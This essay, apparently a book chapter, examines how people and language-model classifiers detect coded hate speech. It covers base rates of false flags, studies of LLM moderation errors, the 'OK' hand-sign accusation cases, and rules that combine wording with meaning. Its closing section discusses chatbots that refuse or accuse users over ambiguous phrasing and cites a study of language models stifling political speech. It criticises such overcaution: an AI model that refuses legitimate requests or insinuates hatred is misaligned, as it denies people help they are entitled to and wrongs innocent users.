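A mistaken label that stays in a database does little harm to the person who wrote the post. ISD's count of about 305,000 antisemitic posts probably included tens of thousands that its model had misclassified, and their authors will never know. Those mistakes mainly harm people who rely on the count. A mistaken label is more serious if a platform uses it to show the post to fewer people or adds it to a running score for the author's account, because the author then suffers for a mistake he can't see and so can't challenge.

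A mistaken removal wrongs the author, who loses a chance to speak, and the readers who would have liked to read the post. An appeal can restore the post too late to be of much use, as when a comment on an election comes back two weeks after the vote. Other people may also learn that a word gets posts deleted and stop using it.

An accusation of hidden hatred is a claim about a person rather than a text. A false one is an insult even if only the author hears it. If others hear it, it can damage his reputation or lead to the loss of his job, and no appeal can make them all forget it. A chatbot makes a private accusation when it answers a request for a speech about "cosmopolitan elites" by saying it won't help spread hatred of Jews. This does less damage than a public accusation, but the user may not have known that the phrase had a second meaning, and usually has nobody to complain to.

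Accusing someone also requires more evidence than labelling a post. If hate speech depends on a shared code, a teenager who learned "goyslop" from videos may have written a post that is correctly labelled hateful, yet it would be false to call him an antisemite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 92% of a detector's flags correctly identify a coded use, but a quarter of the people who wrote those posts didn't know the code. Then only 69% of the flagged authors used it knowingly, and an operator who accused them all would be wrong about nearly one in three.

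Platforms find it hard to remove a post for hate speech without seeming to accuse the person who wrote it. The violation notice is officially about the post, but most people who receive one will feel that someone has called them a bigot.

### How often a flag is right

The invented detector from the discussion of base rates catches 90% of coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. The table shows its results for 10,000 uses of a term in two imaginary communities.

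| Share of uses that are coded | Coded uses caught | Innocent uses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 27% |
| 40% | 3,600 of 4,000 | 300 of 6,000 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in both communities. The lower figure might apply to "globalist" on a general platform, and the higher one to the same word on a forum full of conspiracy theorists. If an operator tested the detector on the forum and then installed it on the general platform, the share of wrong flags would rise from one in 13 to nearly three in four.

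With recall *r* and a share *f* of innocent uses wrongly flagged, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above

*f* / (*r* + *f*)

That is about 5.3% for this detector. A third of all uses would have to be coded for nine in ten flags to be right.

These figures are for single posts, and people write many. Suppose an urban planner uses "inner city" innocently in 20 posts a year. If each post has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least one gets flagged is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a platform that accused people after a single flag would falsely accuse most planners who post like this within a year.

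The model's errors probably aren't independent, so waiting for several flags may not help. A model that misreads one of the planner's posts will tend to misread the others, because she writes about the same subject in the same way. The false flags are then concentrated on fewer people, who look like repeat offenders. Errors on dialect and reclaimed slurs are likely to follow this pattern, since people don't change how they talk from one post to the next. If a platform treated repeated flags as strong evidence, it would be especially confident in its false accusations against people whose posts the model consistently misread.

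### Models that flag harmless sentences

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues measured how often three language models, all now obsolete, mistook harmless text for hate speech. They used 1,200 items each from Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames and 260 from ToxiGen, excluding any with swear words. Half of each set was hateful and half was harmless. They asked each model to classify the items in five ways, such as a plain yes-or-no question, a choice between two lettered answers, and a request for a yes or no followed by an explanation.

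Two of the models, LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b, flagged many harmless items in Latent Hatred and Social Bias Frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. Their example is "vandals target black women Maryland home", a news report about a crime against black women. The models did much better on ToxiGen, where the harmless statements are blander, such as one about Muslims who migrated to the United States in the 19th century.

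Mixtral's results varied greatly with the form of the question. On Social Bias Frames, its precision and recall imply that it flagged every harmless post when it had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", but only about 23% of them when it had to answer yes or no and then explain. On ToxiGen, with the same lettered choice, it flagged none of the harmless statements and missed 84% of the hateful ones. This inconsistency seems worse than over-sensitivity. None of the prompts defined hate speech, so differing definitions don't explain the results, and whether the model flagged a text depended partly on how the researchers laid out the answers.

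GPT-3.5-Turbo was more balanced. On the plain yes-or-no question about Latent Hatred, it flagged 63% of the hateful tweets and about 20% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 76%. But half of the tweets in the test were hateful. If only 2% had been hateful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 6%.

An operator could avoid many false accusations if a model's confidence dropped whenever it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of confidence:

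- the percentage that the model states when asked how sure it is
- how consistently it gives the same answer when the prompt changes
- the probability it assigns to the answer it gives

They scored each confidence measure by how likely it was to rank a correct answer above a wrong one, with 0.5 no better than chance. On Latent Hatred, the three measures scored between 0.50 and 0.67 across the three models. LLaMA-2-7b's confidence on the second and third measures was mostly above 90%, even though the model was often wrong. Acting only on confident verdicts would have prevented few false accusations. Confidence was far more informative on ToxiGen, where GPT-3.5-Turbo's best score was 0.96, but the model made few mistakes there anyway.

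Later models do better, but it is unclear how much better they do on coded terms. In Kim and Lee's tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, flagged 34% of the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred when given no examples and 23% when given eight well-chosen ones. Suppose a current model were as accurate on coded terms as Wang and Song's four models were on HateCheck, catching 96% of coded uses and wrongly flagging 4% of innocent ones. If 2% of uses were coded, only about a third of its flags would be right. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, given how often GPT-4o wrongly flagged student newspaper articles.

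### When background knowledge makes the verdict worse

Giving a model more context about a post might reduce false accusations, and there is some evidence that context has this effect on human readers. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Stefano Menini and colleagues in which the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when annotators saw the surrounding conversation. The study covered abusive language in general rather than coded language, but it suggests that people often assume the worst when they see a post alone.

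Brook and Markov tested background knowledge instead of conversation as context for classifying tweets. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, write a paragraph about each tweet in Latent Hatred, explaining obscure names, relevant events and any implicit meaning or sarcasm. They didn't tell the model that the paragraph would be used to detect hate speech. In the version that worked best, another program converted the tweet and the paragraph into separate lists of numbers, and a small neural network used both lists to classify the tweet.

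Adding the paragraph raised the average F1 score from 0.72 to 0.75, so it presumably corrected more errors than it introduced. But the classifier also newly flagged 187 non-hateful posts (4.4% of the test set) and newly missed 158 hateful ones (3.6%). About 62% of the posts were non-hateful, so roughly 7% of those were falsely flagged when they would not have been without the added information.

One of the 187 tweets began "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life people". Groypers are members of an American white nationalist movement, and Brook and Markov read the tweet as a warning against joining them. Gemini's paragraph about the tweet was accurate, though Brook and Markov suggest that a language model can invent a hateful context where there is none. The paragraph described the movement as white supremacist and antisemitic, and said that the tweet was probably about what happens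 to people who get involved. It did not accuse the tweet's author of anything. The classifier seems to have reacted to the hateful associations of the word "groyper".

The tweet may have been an insider's joke rather than a warning, because the tweets in Latent Hatred come from the accounts of known hate groups. But a joke about ruining your life by becoming a groyper doesn't attack a protected group either, so flagging it is still a mistake. A classifier can't determine which side the author is on just from the meaning of "groyper". GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it flagged Cynthia McKinney for reporting Muslims' fears.

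Adding Gemini's paragraph also made the classifier miss some posts, such as "yes kill all christians", which it had flagged correctly when it saw the tweet alone. Gemini wrote that the tweet supported violence and that many definitions would count it as hate speech, but the classifier then labeled it not hateful. Brook and Markov suspect that a long explanation makes the whole input look descriptive rather than hateful. If so, much of the problem comes from this design, and a language model that read the tweet and the paragraph together might avoid it. They didn't test that. When they asked Gemini directly whether each tweet was hateful, without the paragraph, it scored 0.70.

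Brook and Markov repeated the experiment on memes to detect misogyny. Background knowledge helped more here, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.85, but the classifier also wrongly flagged 63 memes that it had not flagged without it. One showed four pictures of women with captions saying that different things empower different women. Brook and Markov think that words such as "modesty" and "feminism" appear so often in sarcastic memes that the classifier treated a supportive one as sarcastic.

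In some of these cases, the classifier may have been right and the label wrong. Brook and Markov found many doubtful labels in Latent Hatred, including "hate" for a tweet that only links to a report about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin. Such labels could make the classifier look worse or better than it is.

They also warn that a model's generated explanation may be defamatory. This matters most when an operator shows the explanation to people. A fluent paragraph saying that a named person used a known white supremacist signal is a more specific accusation than the label "hateful", and it will sound well informed even when it is wrong.

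### Two people accused over a hand sign

Humans made the same sort of mistake in two well-known cases involving the "OK" sign, a circle of thumb and index finger with the other fingers extended. THV11, an American television station, explains that 4chan users spread a hoax claiming that the fingers formed the letters W and P, for "white power". According to the ADL, extremists later adopted the sign sincerely. The ADL classified it as a hate symbol in 2019, Deseret News reports, but also describes it as harmless in "most contexts", in a passage quoted by The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. Like "88", the sign therefore has a real covert meaning that most people who use it don't intend.

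In 2020 a driver near San Diego photographed Emmanuel Cafferty's arm hanging out of the window of his employer's truck and posted the picture on Twitter. Cafferty worked for San Diego Gas & Electric. The post claimed that he was making a white power symbol near a Black Lives Matter rally, according to The Hill's *California man fired over alleged white power sign*. His supervisor suspended him, and he lost his job a few days later. Cafferty told NBC 7 San Diego that he had been cracking his knuckles and hadn't known that the sign had another meaning.

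The company maintained that its investigation was "good faith and thorough". But the man who posted the picture later told a local station that he may have "misinterpreted the situation" and had never wanted Cafferty to lose his job, according to the opinion piece *The Cancel Culture is Costing Innocent People Their Jobs*. In April 2021, La Prensa's *SDG&E Employee Fired Over Alleged White Supremacist Hand Sign is a Latino* reported that there was no evidence that Cafferty had racist intentions or even knew what the sign meant. He was still out of work and about to lose his apartment.

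Later that month, Kelly Donohue appeared on the quiz show Jeopardy! as a three-time champion. While the host introduced him, he tapped his chest with three fingers extended and his thumb and forefinger together. Nearly 600 former contestants signed an open letter demanding an apology from him and the producers. The letter, quoted in TV Insider's *Former ‘Jeopardy!’ Contestants Raise Concerns*, objected to the message he had communicated, "either intentionally or unintentionally". Donohue said he had been counting his wins.

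Snopes, a fact-checking website, checked the record and found that Donohue had held up one finger after his first win and two after his second. It concluded that the context didn't support the accusation. THV11 adds that extremists generally display the circle clearly, while Donohue held his fingers sideways.

The signatories could answer that they never claimed to know what Donohue meant. Another line of their letter begins "Regardless of his stated intent", and a gesture can upset viewers whatever the person making it intends. That is a fair point about the gesture and might have justified asking the producers to edit it out, but it is a weaker reason to demand an apology from Donohue. In The Week's *Jeopardy! contestant accused of 'racist dog whistle' says he regrets 'terrible misunderstanding'*, the accusation has become one of dog whistling, which by the usual definition requires intent.

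These two cases show how an accusation can be wrong even when the accusers know the code. The accusers were right that white supremacists use the sign but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about the man they accused. Two cases can't show how often such accusations are false, especially since both became famous because they seemed unjust, and correct accusations get less coverage.

A model could make mistakes like these far faster than people with cameras can, and a supervisor might trust it more than they would a stranger on Twitter. Unlike with a crowd, though, an operator can measure a model's false-positive rate and change the model or its instructions if the rate is too high.

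### The argument for caution

The argument against accusing people of hidden hatred on thin evidence has three premises.

1. Outsiders can rarely check a hidden intent.
2. People tend to treat a denial as confirmation.
3. The errors fall on people who don't know the code.

If these claims are true, an accuser will seldom discover a mistake, the accused can't correct it, and the people who suffer will be those who had no chance to avoid it. So neither a person nor a model should accuse someone of hidden hatred based only on a coded expression.

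Snopes (2018) supports the first premise in an article on earlier accusations over the hand sign. In 2017, Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, was photographed apparently making it. Without video, nobody could tell whether he had done it on purpose or had spread his fingers while adjusting his suit. A White House intern who made the sign in a group photograph said that he was imitating a gesture of Trump's. Snopes concludes that we can't discern anyone's true intentions because "we can't read minds", which is slightly too pessimistic. Courts infer intent without reading minds, and Donohue's earlier appearances were good evidence of his. But nobody can infer intent from a single ambiguous gesture or post.

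The second premise is harder to support from these cases. The former contestants set Donohue's denial aside rather than treating it as proof of guilt, though that mistake is tempting because deniability is part of what makes a dog whistle. A denial is almost worthless as evidence in either direction, since both guilty and innocent people can be expected to deny the charge. Suppose that 95% of guilty people deny it and 99% of innocent people do. Someone who thought the accused had a 50% chance of being guilty should lower this to about 49% after hearing a denial.

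The details of a denial can be much stronger evidence than the denial itself. Donohue's explanation implied that he had held up one finger and then two on earlier shows, which anyone could check. If he were lying, he would have had to plan the whole sequence. Cafferty's explanation couldn't be checked this way. Most innocent people are in his position, since few of us keep records of why we moved our hands or chose a word.

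The third premise, that false accusations fall on people who don't know the code, is only partly right. People who know that "88" is a code can keep it out of their usernames, and bigots who know that moderators are watching for it can switch to something else. That leaves people who have never heard of the code to use it by mistake, and recent immigrants, older people and teenagers are probably over-represented among them. But some false accusations fall on journalists and historians who know the code well and mention it in order to discuss it. If anything, this strengthens the argument for caution, since false accusations would then also silence the people best placed to explain the codes.

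### Whether caution protects the bigots

Critics of this argument can reply that the purpose of dog whistles is deniability. In remarks that Saul quotes, Lee Atwater said that by 1968 an open racial slur "hurts you. Backfires." The penalty for slurs gave politicians a reason to speak in code. A platform that requires proof of intent before acting against coded language gives them the protection they wanted, and the most skilful bigots benefit most. The rule would catch careless and confused speakers, while the people targeted would have to put up with attacks that everyone around them pretended not to notice. Someone has to bear the consequences of doubt, and it seems unfair for it always to be the targets.

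This reply is strong when the question is whether to label or remove a post, because neither step requires a finding about the author's mind. A platform can delete a username containing "1488" because of how readers understand the number, whatever the owner intended. It would be a mistake to require proof of intent first.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of accusing people. Accusing someone of sending a secret message means claiming that he intended it. If evidence of intent is hard to find, many guilty people will escape, but that difficulty isn't evidence that any particular person is guilty. An accuser who lowers the standard of evidence will catch more bigots but also accuse more innocent people, with no way to tell them apart.

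The argument supports requiring some evidence beyond the coded expression, but not a confession. People who speak in code often provide such evidence. James Fishback followed "goyslop" with a joke about gentiles, and the wellness post tagged #goyslop was also tagged #noticer. The drawback of this cautious rule is that it misses people who are careful enough to leave no other evidence.

How high the standard should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person is guilty, *B* the good that acting does if he is guilty, and *C* the harm that it does if he is innocent. Acting is worthwhile on balance only if

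*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If falsely calling someone an antisemite does nine times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, the accuser needs to be at least 90% sure. If a mistaken removal does only as much harm as a correct one does good, 50% is enough. People will disagree about the numbers, and someone who has spent years reading coded threats may put *B* much higher than someone who has never received one. But to justify accusing people over the flags in the first row of the table, where *p* is 27%, a correct accusation would have to do at least about 2.7 times as much good as a false one does harm, and more after allowing for unwitting authors.

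Public accusations can do some good. The Willie Horton advertisement seems to have lost some of its influence on voters after Jesse Jackson called it racist, which a private removal notice could not have achieved. But Jackson was criticising a widely broadcast advertisement, and a presidential campaign can answer its critics on the evening news. A model that reports a stranger's hand gesture to their employer gives voters no information they need. Someone can also explain publicly what a phrase conveys without judging everyone who has used it, though those people may well feel accused anyway.

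### Listeners who are too alert

Too much suspicion can also harm people whom nobody accuses. In *Dogwhistles*, a talk given in Gothenburg, McCready (2022) argues that searching for dog whistles can make people hypervigilant and disrupt social cohesion. A listener who knows that respectable phrases can hide contempt has a reason to examine all of them. Most will be innocent, but finding nothing wrong doesn't reassure her, because a good dog whistle looks just like ordinary speech.

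A prompt can put a model in the same position if it includes a warning that hateful people disguise their meaning and instructions to find the disguise. When a sentence is innocent, the model can then report only that it found no evidence. ElSherief and colleagues' annotators had to write down a hateful implication for every tweet they saw, and their work shows how much that kind of search can turn up.

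McCready connects over-alert listeners with the question of when speakers give up dog whistling and signal their personas openly. One possible connection is that a code hides little once most listeners are watching for it, so the speaker may as well be blunt. Vigilance would then lead some speakers to express their hatred openly, in terms that even a word list can catch. That would help moderators, though it might not feel like a benefit to the people who have to read the blunt version.

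Innocent speakers also react, and their reaction can make the suspicion look justified. In the community where 200 of 10,000 uses of a word are coded, suppose that fear of an accusation leads innocent speakers to drop nine-tenths of their uses. That leaves 980 innocent uses and the same 200 coded ones, so the base rate rises from 2% to about 17%. The same detector would now be right in about 79% of its flags instead of 27%. An operator looking only at that figure would think the detector had improved, even though the bigots had carried on as before and innocent speakers had given up about 8,800 harmless uses of the word.

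## Rules that combine wording and meaning

A platform already combines wording and meaning if it deletes "1488" because of how readers understand it, but doesn't call anyone a neo-Nazi without further evidence. Rules can combine the two in at least four ways.

- List plus context: a post is hateful if it contains a listed term and something else in the post or thread fits the covert meaning.
- Informed reader: a post is hateful if a reasonable reader who knows both the coded and the ordinary use would take it as demeaning a protected group, whatever the author intended.
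- Separate standards: moderators judge the post by what it conveys, but say nothing about the author without evidence that he knew the code.
- Graded response: the platform does more to a post the surer it is that the post is hateful.

The list-plus-context and informed-reader rules are ways to decide whether a post is hateful. The separate-standards and graded-response rules cover what to do about the post, so a platform could combine them with either of the first two. The table shows how each rule applies to the four test cases.

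| Rule | A. Slur used to attack | B. Slur quoted to condemn it | C. "The cosmopolitans own the banks and look after their own" | D. "Singapore is a cosmopolitan city" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List plus context | Hateful | Not hateful, if the moderator sees that the speaker objects to the slur | Hateful, if "cosmopolitan" is on the list | Not hateful |
| Informed reader | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | Not hateful |
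| Separate standards | Remove, and the slur is some evidence about the author | Leave up | Remove, but don't accuse the author on this post alone | Leave up |
| Graded response | Remove | Leave up | Remove or send to a moderator, depending on confidence | Leave up |

All four do well here, partly because the coded sentence is so clumsy. "The cosmopolitans have ruined this country" is a harder case, since an antisemite and an opponent of free trade could both have written it.

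### A listed term and a second sign

Under list plus context, a moderator or model uses the list to pick out posts for a closer look, then checks each one for something that the covert meaning explains better than the ordinary one. The line about looking after "their own" is a good example, because worldly people aren't known for their loyalty to one another, but antisemites have long said this about Jews. The word "banks" would be a poor second sign by itself, since many people writing about Singapore mention its banks. A rule that banned "cosmopolitan" near "bank" would still be a word list, because it wouldn't take the post's meaning into account.

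Meta's rule on "Zionist" has this form, with a claim such as control of the media as the second sign.

The rule keeps some of the fair notice that makes word lists attractive, because people can learn which words need care. They can still use those words in the ordinary way. The rule also stops moderators from looking for codes in unlisted words, which protects speakers from being accused of meanings they didn't intend.

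Some coded posts include a second sign that makes their meaning clear. CyberWell (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and the video makes it hard to read the emoji literally.

In other posts, the second sign is elsewhere on the page. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes comments under a news post about the murder of Israeli embassy workers in Washington. Some commenters wrote "promised 3,000 years ago" to mock the Jewish connection to the land of Israel. The same words could appear in a sermon. A filter that checks each comment separately, as many do, cannot detect the context that makes these comments cruel.

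In the invented example used earlier, 1% of uses of "cosmopolitan" are hateful. If a rule also required a second sign, found in 60% of hateful posts and 1% of innocent ones, the share of flagged posts that are hateful would rise from 1% to about 38%. That is much better than a word list alone, but most flags would still be wrong, and the rule would miss the 40% of hateful posts whose writers are careful to leave no second sign. It would also miss new codes until someone lists them.

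Most of the people this rule wrongly flags are writing about coded language. A historian who explains that Stalin's officials called Jews "cosmopolitans" and accused them of disloyalty puts the listed term, the group and the accusation in one sentence. The rule needs an exception for writing that discusses such language, and a moderator can apply that exception only by judging whether the writer is reporting the accusation or making it.

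### A reasonable, informed reader

The informed-reader rule is a version of audience understanding in which the audience is a reasonable reader who knows the code. She has to know the code because most people miss a successful dog whistle and would excuse it. She also has to be reasonable, so that one suspicious person can't condemn an innocent sentence. The rule doesn't require proof of intent, and researchers could test a verdict by showing the whole thread to people who can explain the word's ordinary and coded uses and asking how they understand the word there.

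The result depends on whether the rule covers any message a reasonable reader *could* hear or only the one she most likely *would* hear. When Karen Aroesty of the ADL called it "completely understandable" that Jewish listeners heard antisemitic tropes in Josh Hawley's speech, she was saying that a reasonable person could hear them. A rule using that standard would cover his speech and a good deal of other political talk. If the message has to be the most likely reading, Hawley's sentence is probably not hate speech, since an informed reader would find that an attack on a social class explains it at least as well. For the same reason, the rule would not cover the sentence about cosmopolitans ruining the country.

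The best objection to the informed-reader test is that no such reader exists, so whoever applies the rule has to imagine one. For "From the river to the sea", one moderator may imagine an Israeli who lost a cousin on October 7, and another may imagine a Palestinian whose grandparents fled in 1948. Both readers are reasonable and know the slogan's history. A company could require informed readers of different backgrounds to agree before it removes anything, which would leave most uses of the slogan up. That is also a position in the dispute, but the company could at least state it openly.

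The rule is also hard on people who use a code without knowing it. A teenager who posted "goyslop" and meant only burgers would still have his post removed if informed readers took it as an attack on Jews. The objection that this punishes him for other people's beliefs is much stronger if the platform also suspends his account, because removal alone takes down only one post.

Language models easily meet half of this standard because they can recognize far more codes than any moderator or most bigots. The other half, being reasonable, is harder for them. For example, the classifier flagged a warning that people shouldn't become groypers because groypers are hateful.

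### One standard for the post and another for its author

Separate standards would change what a platform tells people. A notice might read, "We removed this post because many readers recognise 1488 as a neo-Nazi code. We have not concluded that you meant it that way." Meta partly follows this approach when it removes an uncaptioned rune without giving the account a strike.

The notice also provides evidence for later. An author who posts "1488" again the day after reading it can no longer truthfully say that he had never heard of the code. This partly answers the complaint that a high standard for accusations protects bigots, because ignorance becomes a less plausible excuse each time someone uses a code after it has been clearly explained to him.

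This reasoning depends on the original removals being correct. If a model keeps misreading the urban planner's posts about inner cities, the notices she receives are not evidence that she means anything hateful. A person should confirm that at least one of the posts was coded before anyone treats the later ones as defiance.

In practice, the two standards tend to merge. Removals raise an account's score, and a high score leads to suspension, so a platform can treat someone as a bigot without anyone checking whether he is one. Conversely, a careful bigot could lose post after post and keep his account because each moderator sees only one removal and not the pattern.

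### Responses that grow with confidence

Under the earlier formula for when to act, *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), actions that would do more harm to an innocent person need a higher probability of hatred. Sending a post to a human moderator does very little harm, so even a 10% chance might justify it. With the same invented numbers as before, removal would need 50% and a public accusation 90%.

The harm a post could do to others matters as well as confidence about what it means. A 40% chance that a post is a coded call to attack a synagogue tonight is a better reason to act than an 80% chance that it is a coded sneer. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, says in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* that the Board would draw the line at speech that is a "direct and likely" cause of real-world harm such as physical attacks.

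But a model's own confidence is a poor source for the percentages. Zhang and colleagues found that it did little to separate right from wrong verdicts on implicit hate. Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that a model is right either. Melis and colleagues ran each of their models three times on every sentence in HateCheck. Mistral gave the same verdict all three times on about 96% of the sentences, yet it missed 42% of those that demeaned a group by implication.

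Checking a sample of the system's past flags for the same term on the same platform gives a better measure of reliability than the model's confidence score, because a model can assign 95% confidence to a kind of verdict it usually gets wrong. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes a principle that companies should use automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". The confidence this principle requires is in the system's record.

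Some of the models that Patel and colleagues tested on detecting antisemitism answered "Ambiguous" or "Cannot be determined without context". The researchers needed a yes or no to compute their scores, so they counted these answers as invalid, along with refusals and answers that ran too long. The smaller Gemma model gave invalid answers about 15% of the time. A moderation system could instead send posts that a model labels ambiguous to a person.

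Graded response typically fails by spreading mild measures widely and quietly. Suppose a platform shows a post to fewer people whenever it is 30% sure that the post is hateful. If that figure is accurate, seven in ten of the affected posts are innocent, and the people who wrote them probably never find out. A good dog whistle is designed to leave everyone about 30% sure, so the most skilful attacks receive the mildest response.

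Grading also doesn't help when people disagree about values. Everyone knows what the protester with the one-state sign means, but they disagree about whether it is hateful, so calling the sign "50% hateful" would describe nobody's view.

### What published definitions say about codes

Most of the short definitions that platforms publish don't mention coded language. Melis and colleagues reproduce three. Under Twitter's, users may not "promote violence against, threaten, or harass" people over characteristics such as race. YouTube's covers content "promoting violence or hatred". Facebook's older text requires a "direct attack", and Meta's policy of March 2026 still did. All three describe what a speaker does to a group, so a moderator could apply them to coded speech, but they don't explain how to recognise it.

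A platform's detailed rules can be much more specific than its definition. Meta's definition doesn't mention codes, but its rules for "Zionist" and for symbols with common innocent uses combine a list with a check of context.

When Melis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to define hate speech, its definition covered communication that "seeks to demean, intimidate, discriminate against, or incite violence". The words "seeks to" make intent a requirement, so someone who uses "goyslop" without knowing its coded meaning has not committed hate speech under this definition. The definition is a chatbot's answer to a question, not OpenAI's policy, but an operator who pasted it into a moderation prompt would adopt the intent requirement without noticing.

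### What a changed definition does to a model's verdicts

To find out how much such choices matter, Melis and colleagues broke twenty existing definitions into fourteen parts. Some parts, such as the target and the hostile content, appear in almost every definition. Others are optional, such as a list of protected characteristics, the possible consequences of hate speech, an exception, or a statement that hate can be implicit. They gave most of these parts a fixed wording and combined them into new definitions that differed only in which parts they contained.

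Implicit hate, according to the added phrase, can be "indirect or coded language that uses Irony, Stereotypes, or Misinformation". The exception covers attacks on a person's personality, ideas or opinions. The table shows the effect of adding the phrase and the exception to a base definition with a list of characteristics. "Innocent" refers to HateCheck sentences that resemble hate but are not hateful, such as "Saying that you hate women shows how misguided you are". "Hateful" refers to less direct hateful HateCheck sentences, such as "Never trust a single word said by a woman".

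| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3: innocent flagged | Llama 3: hateful missed | Mistral: innocent flagged | Mistral: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.59% | 1.73% | 34.81% | 18.75% |
| With the implicit-hate sentence | 67.18% | 0.36% | 28.36% | 15.71% |
| With the exception | 53.92% | 1.61% | 23.26% | 27.14% |
| With both | 60.28% | 1.61% | 26.04% | 21.84% |

The implicit-hate sentence made Llama 3 flag more sentences, both hateful and innocent. Llama's base definition alone gave error rates of 60.00% and 1.61%. With the sentence and the list of characteristics added, the model caught about 12 more of every 1,000 hateful sentences but wrongly flagged about 72 more of every 1,000 innocent ones. On a platform where innocent posts far outnumber hateful ones, the additional wrongful flags would far outnumber the additional hateful posts caught. Mistral made fewer errors of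 both kinds with the sentence than with no definition.

The exception helped Mistral avoid flagging innocent sentences but made it miss many more hateful ones. Using both clauses gave results between those of each clause alone. An operator can't assume that combining a clause against missed hatred with a clause against false flags will reduce both kinds of error.

Llama 3 did worse on HateCheck when given HateCheck's own definition of hate speech. Its macro-F1 score, which averages F1 over the hateful and non-hateful classes, was 84.82 with no definition and 76.72 with that one. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen HateCheck during training, in which case it may have done better from memory than by following instructions.

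We can't judge from these results how well the combined rules would work, because none of the definitions required a second sign or described a reader. The implicit-hate sentence is a warning that codes exist, but it includes no test for telling coded uses from innocent ones.

The choice of model can matter more than the definition. The next table averages each model's errors on HateCheck over all the definitions.

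| HateCheck sentences | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs missed | 5.18% | 38.97% | 18.03% |
| Reclaimed slurs wrongly flagged | 70.71% | 5.27% | 48.26% |
| Implied insults missed | 4.59% | 42.45% | 28.90% |
| Condemned quotations wrongly flagged | 93.75% | 76.63% | 84.81% |

If a gay man proudly used a slur for himself, a platform using Mistral would nearly always keep his post and one using Llama 3 would usually remove it, though both could publish the same policy. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fasching and Lelkes that also found inconsistent judgements across moderation systems built on different models. Newer models make far fewer errors on HateCheck, but Wang and Song showed that they still differ over particular groups.

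Leaving out the definition doesn't make a system neutral. When Patel and colleagues asked their eight models to define antisemitism, five referred to the IHRA definition without being asked about it. A platform that asked one of those five whether a post was antisemitic could apply that definition without having chosen it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), points out that most platforms adapt an existing model rather than train their own, so a developer's choices spread to many platforms.

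Adding the bare IHRA definition to a prompt that simply asked whether a post was antisemitic left most models' scores about the same or slightly lower. Only one model clearly improved, by 0.03. If a model has already absorbed a definition, repeating it adds little, and a company that wants the model to apply a different one may have to do more than name it.

### What a chatbot can do that a classifier can't

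A classifier has to decide whether a finished post is hate speech, but a chatbot often doesn't need to, because the text it is helping with is still being written. The chatbot can ask what the user means, explain how others may hear a phrase, suggest a different one, or decline to write it.

Suppose a mother asks for a banner slogan for the last game of the school football season. Her son Danny, the quarterback, wears number 14, and his favourite receiver, Luis, wears 88. She suggests "1488 Forever".

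If the chatbot writes the slogan without comment, she may hang a neo-Nazi code over a school playing field. Someone will photograph it, and she could end up in the same trouble as Emmanuel Cafferty, with an explanation just as true and just as hard to prove. If the chatbot refuses and says it won't help spread hate, it insults a woman who wanted to celebrate two teenagers and who may not understand what she has done wrong.

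She has already explained what 1488 means, so asking her would add nothing. If she had requested only "something catchy with 1488 in it", asking would help, because her answer would affect what to write. But her answer would be weak evidence of her motives, since a neo-Nazi could make up a quarterback to explain the number.

The chatbot could instead say that many people recognise 1488 as a neo-Nazi code, so spectators might badly misread the banner, and suggest "From Danny to Luis, one last time". This reply gives a proud mother a better banner without accusing her of anything. It is also right if the user is a neo-Nazi lying about being her, because it tells him nothing new and leaves out the number. The chatbot therefore doesn't have to estimate which of them it is talking to.

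She might reply that she understands and wants the number anyway. The chatbot could then decline to use it because of how the crowd will read it, again without claiming anything about her. Refusing would achieve little, since she can paint four digits herself. It matters more when the chatbot would give a bigot something useful, such as fifty new ways to say "Jews" that a filter won't catch.

Explanations can also do harm, so a chatbot shouldn't give one at every opportunity. If a bakery that opened in 1988 wants "Fresh since '88" on its window, the chatbot should provide the slogan without comment. Hardly anyone would read the 88 as a Nazi salute, and raising the possibility would make the baker nervous about an ordinary number. A chatbot can also invent a code, as GPT-4 did when it wrongly explained a coded post. It should warn people only about codes that are well documented and that their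 audience is likely to notice.

A request for a speech against "cosmopolitan elites" is a case between the banner and the bakery. The chatbot could write a speech about free trade and executives who move jobs abroad, mention that "cosmopolitan" reminds some listeners of an old smear against Jews, and let the user decide whether to change the word. If the user then asks for a list of Jewish bankers to go with the speech, that request is the second sign, and the chatbot has good reason to decline.

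A language model that refuses too readily would deprive people of help with legitimate political speech. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, examines this concern in widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A user who asks why a phrase alarms many Jews has an even stronger claim to an answer, because without one he would be more likely to repeat the phrase.

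### The Oversight Board's consultation on language models

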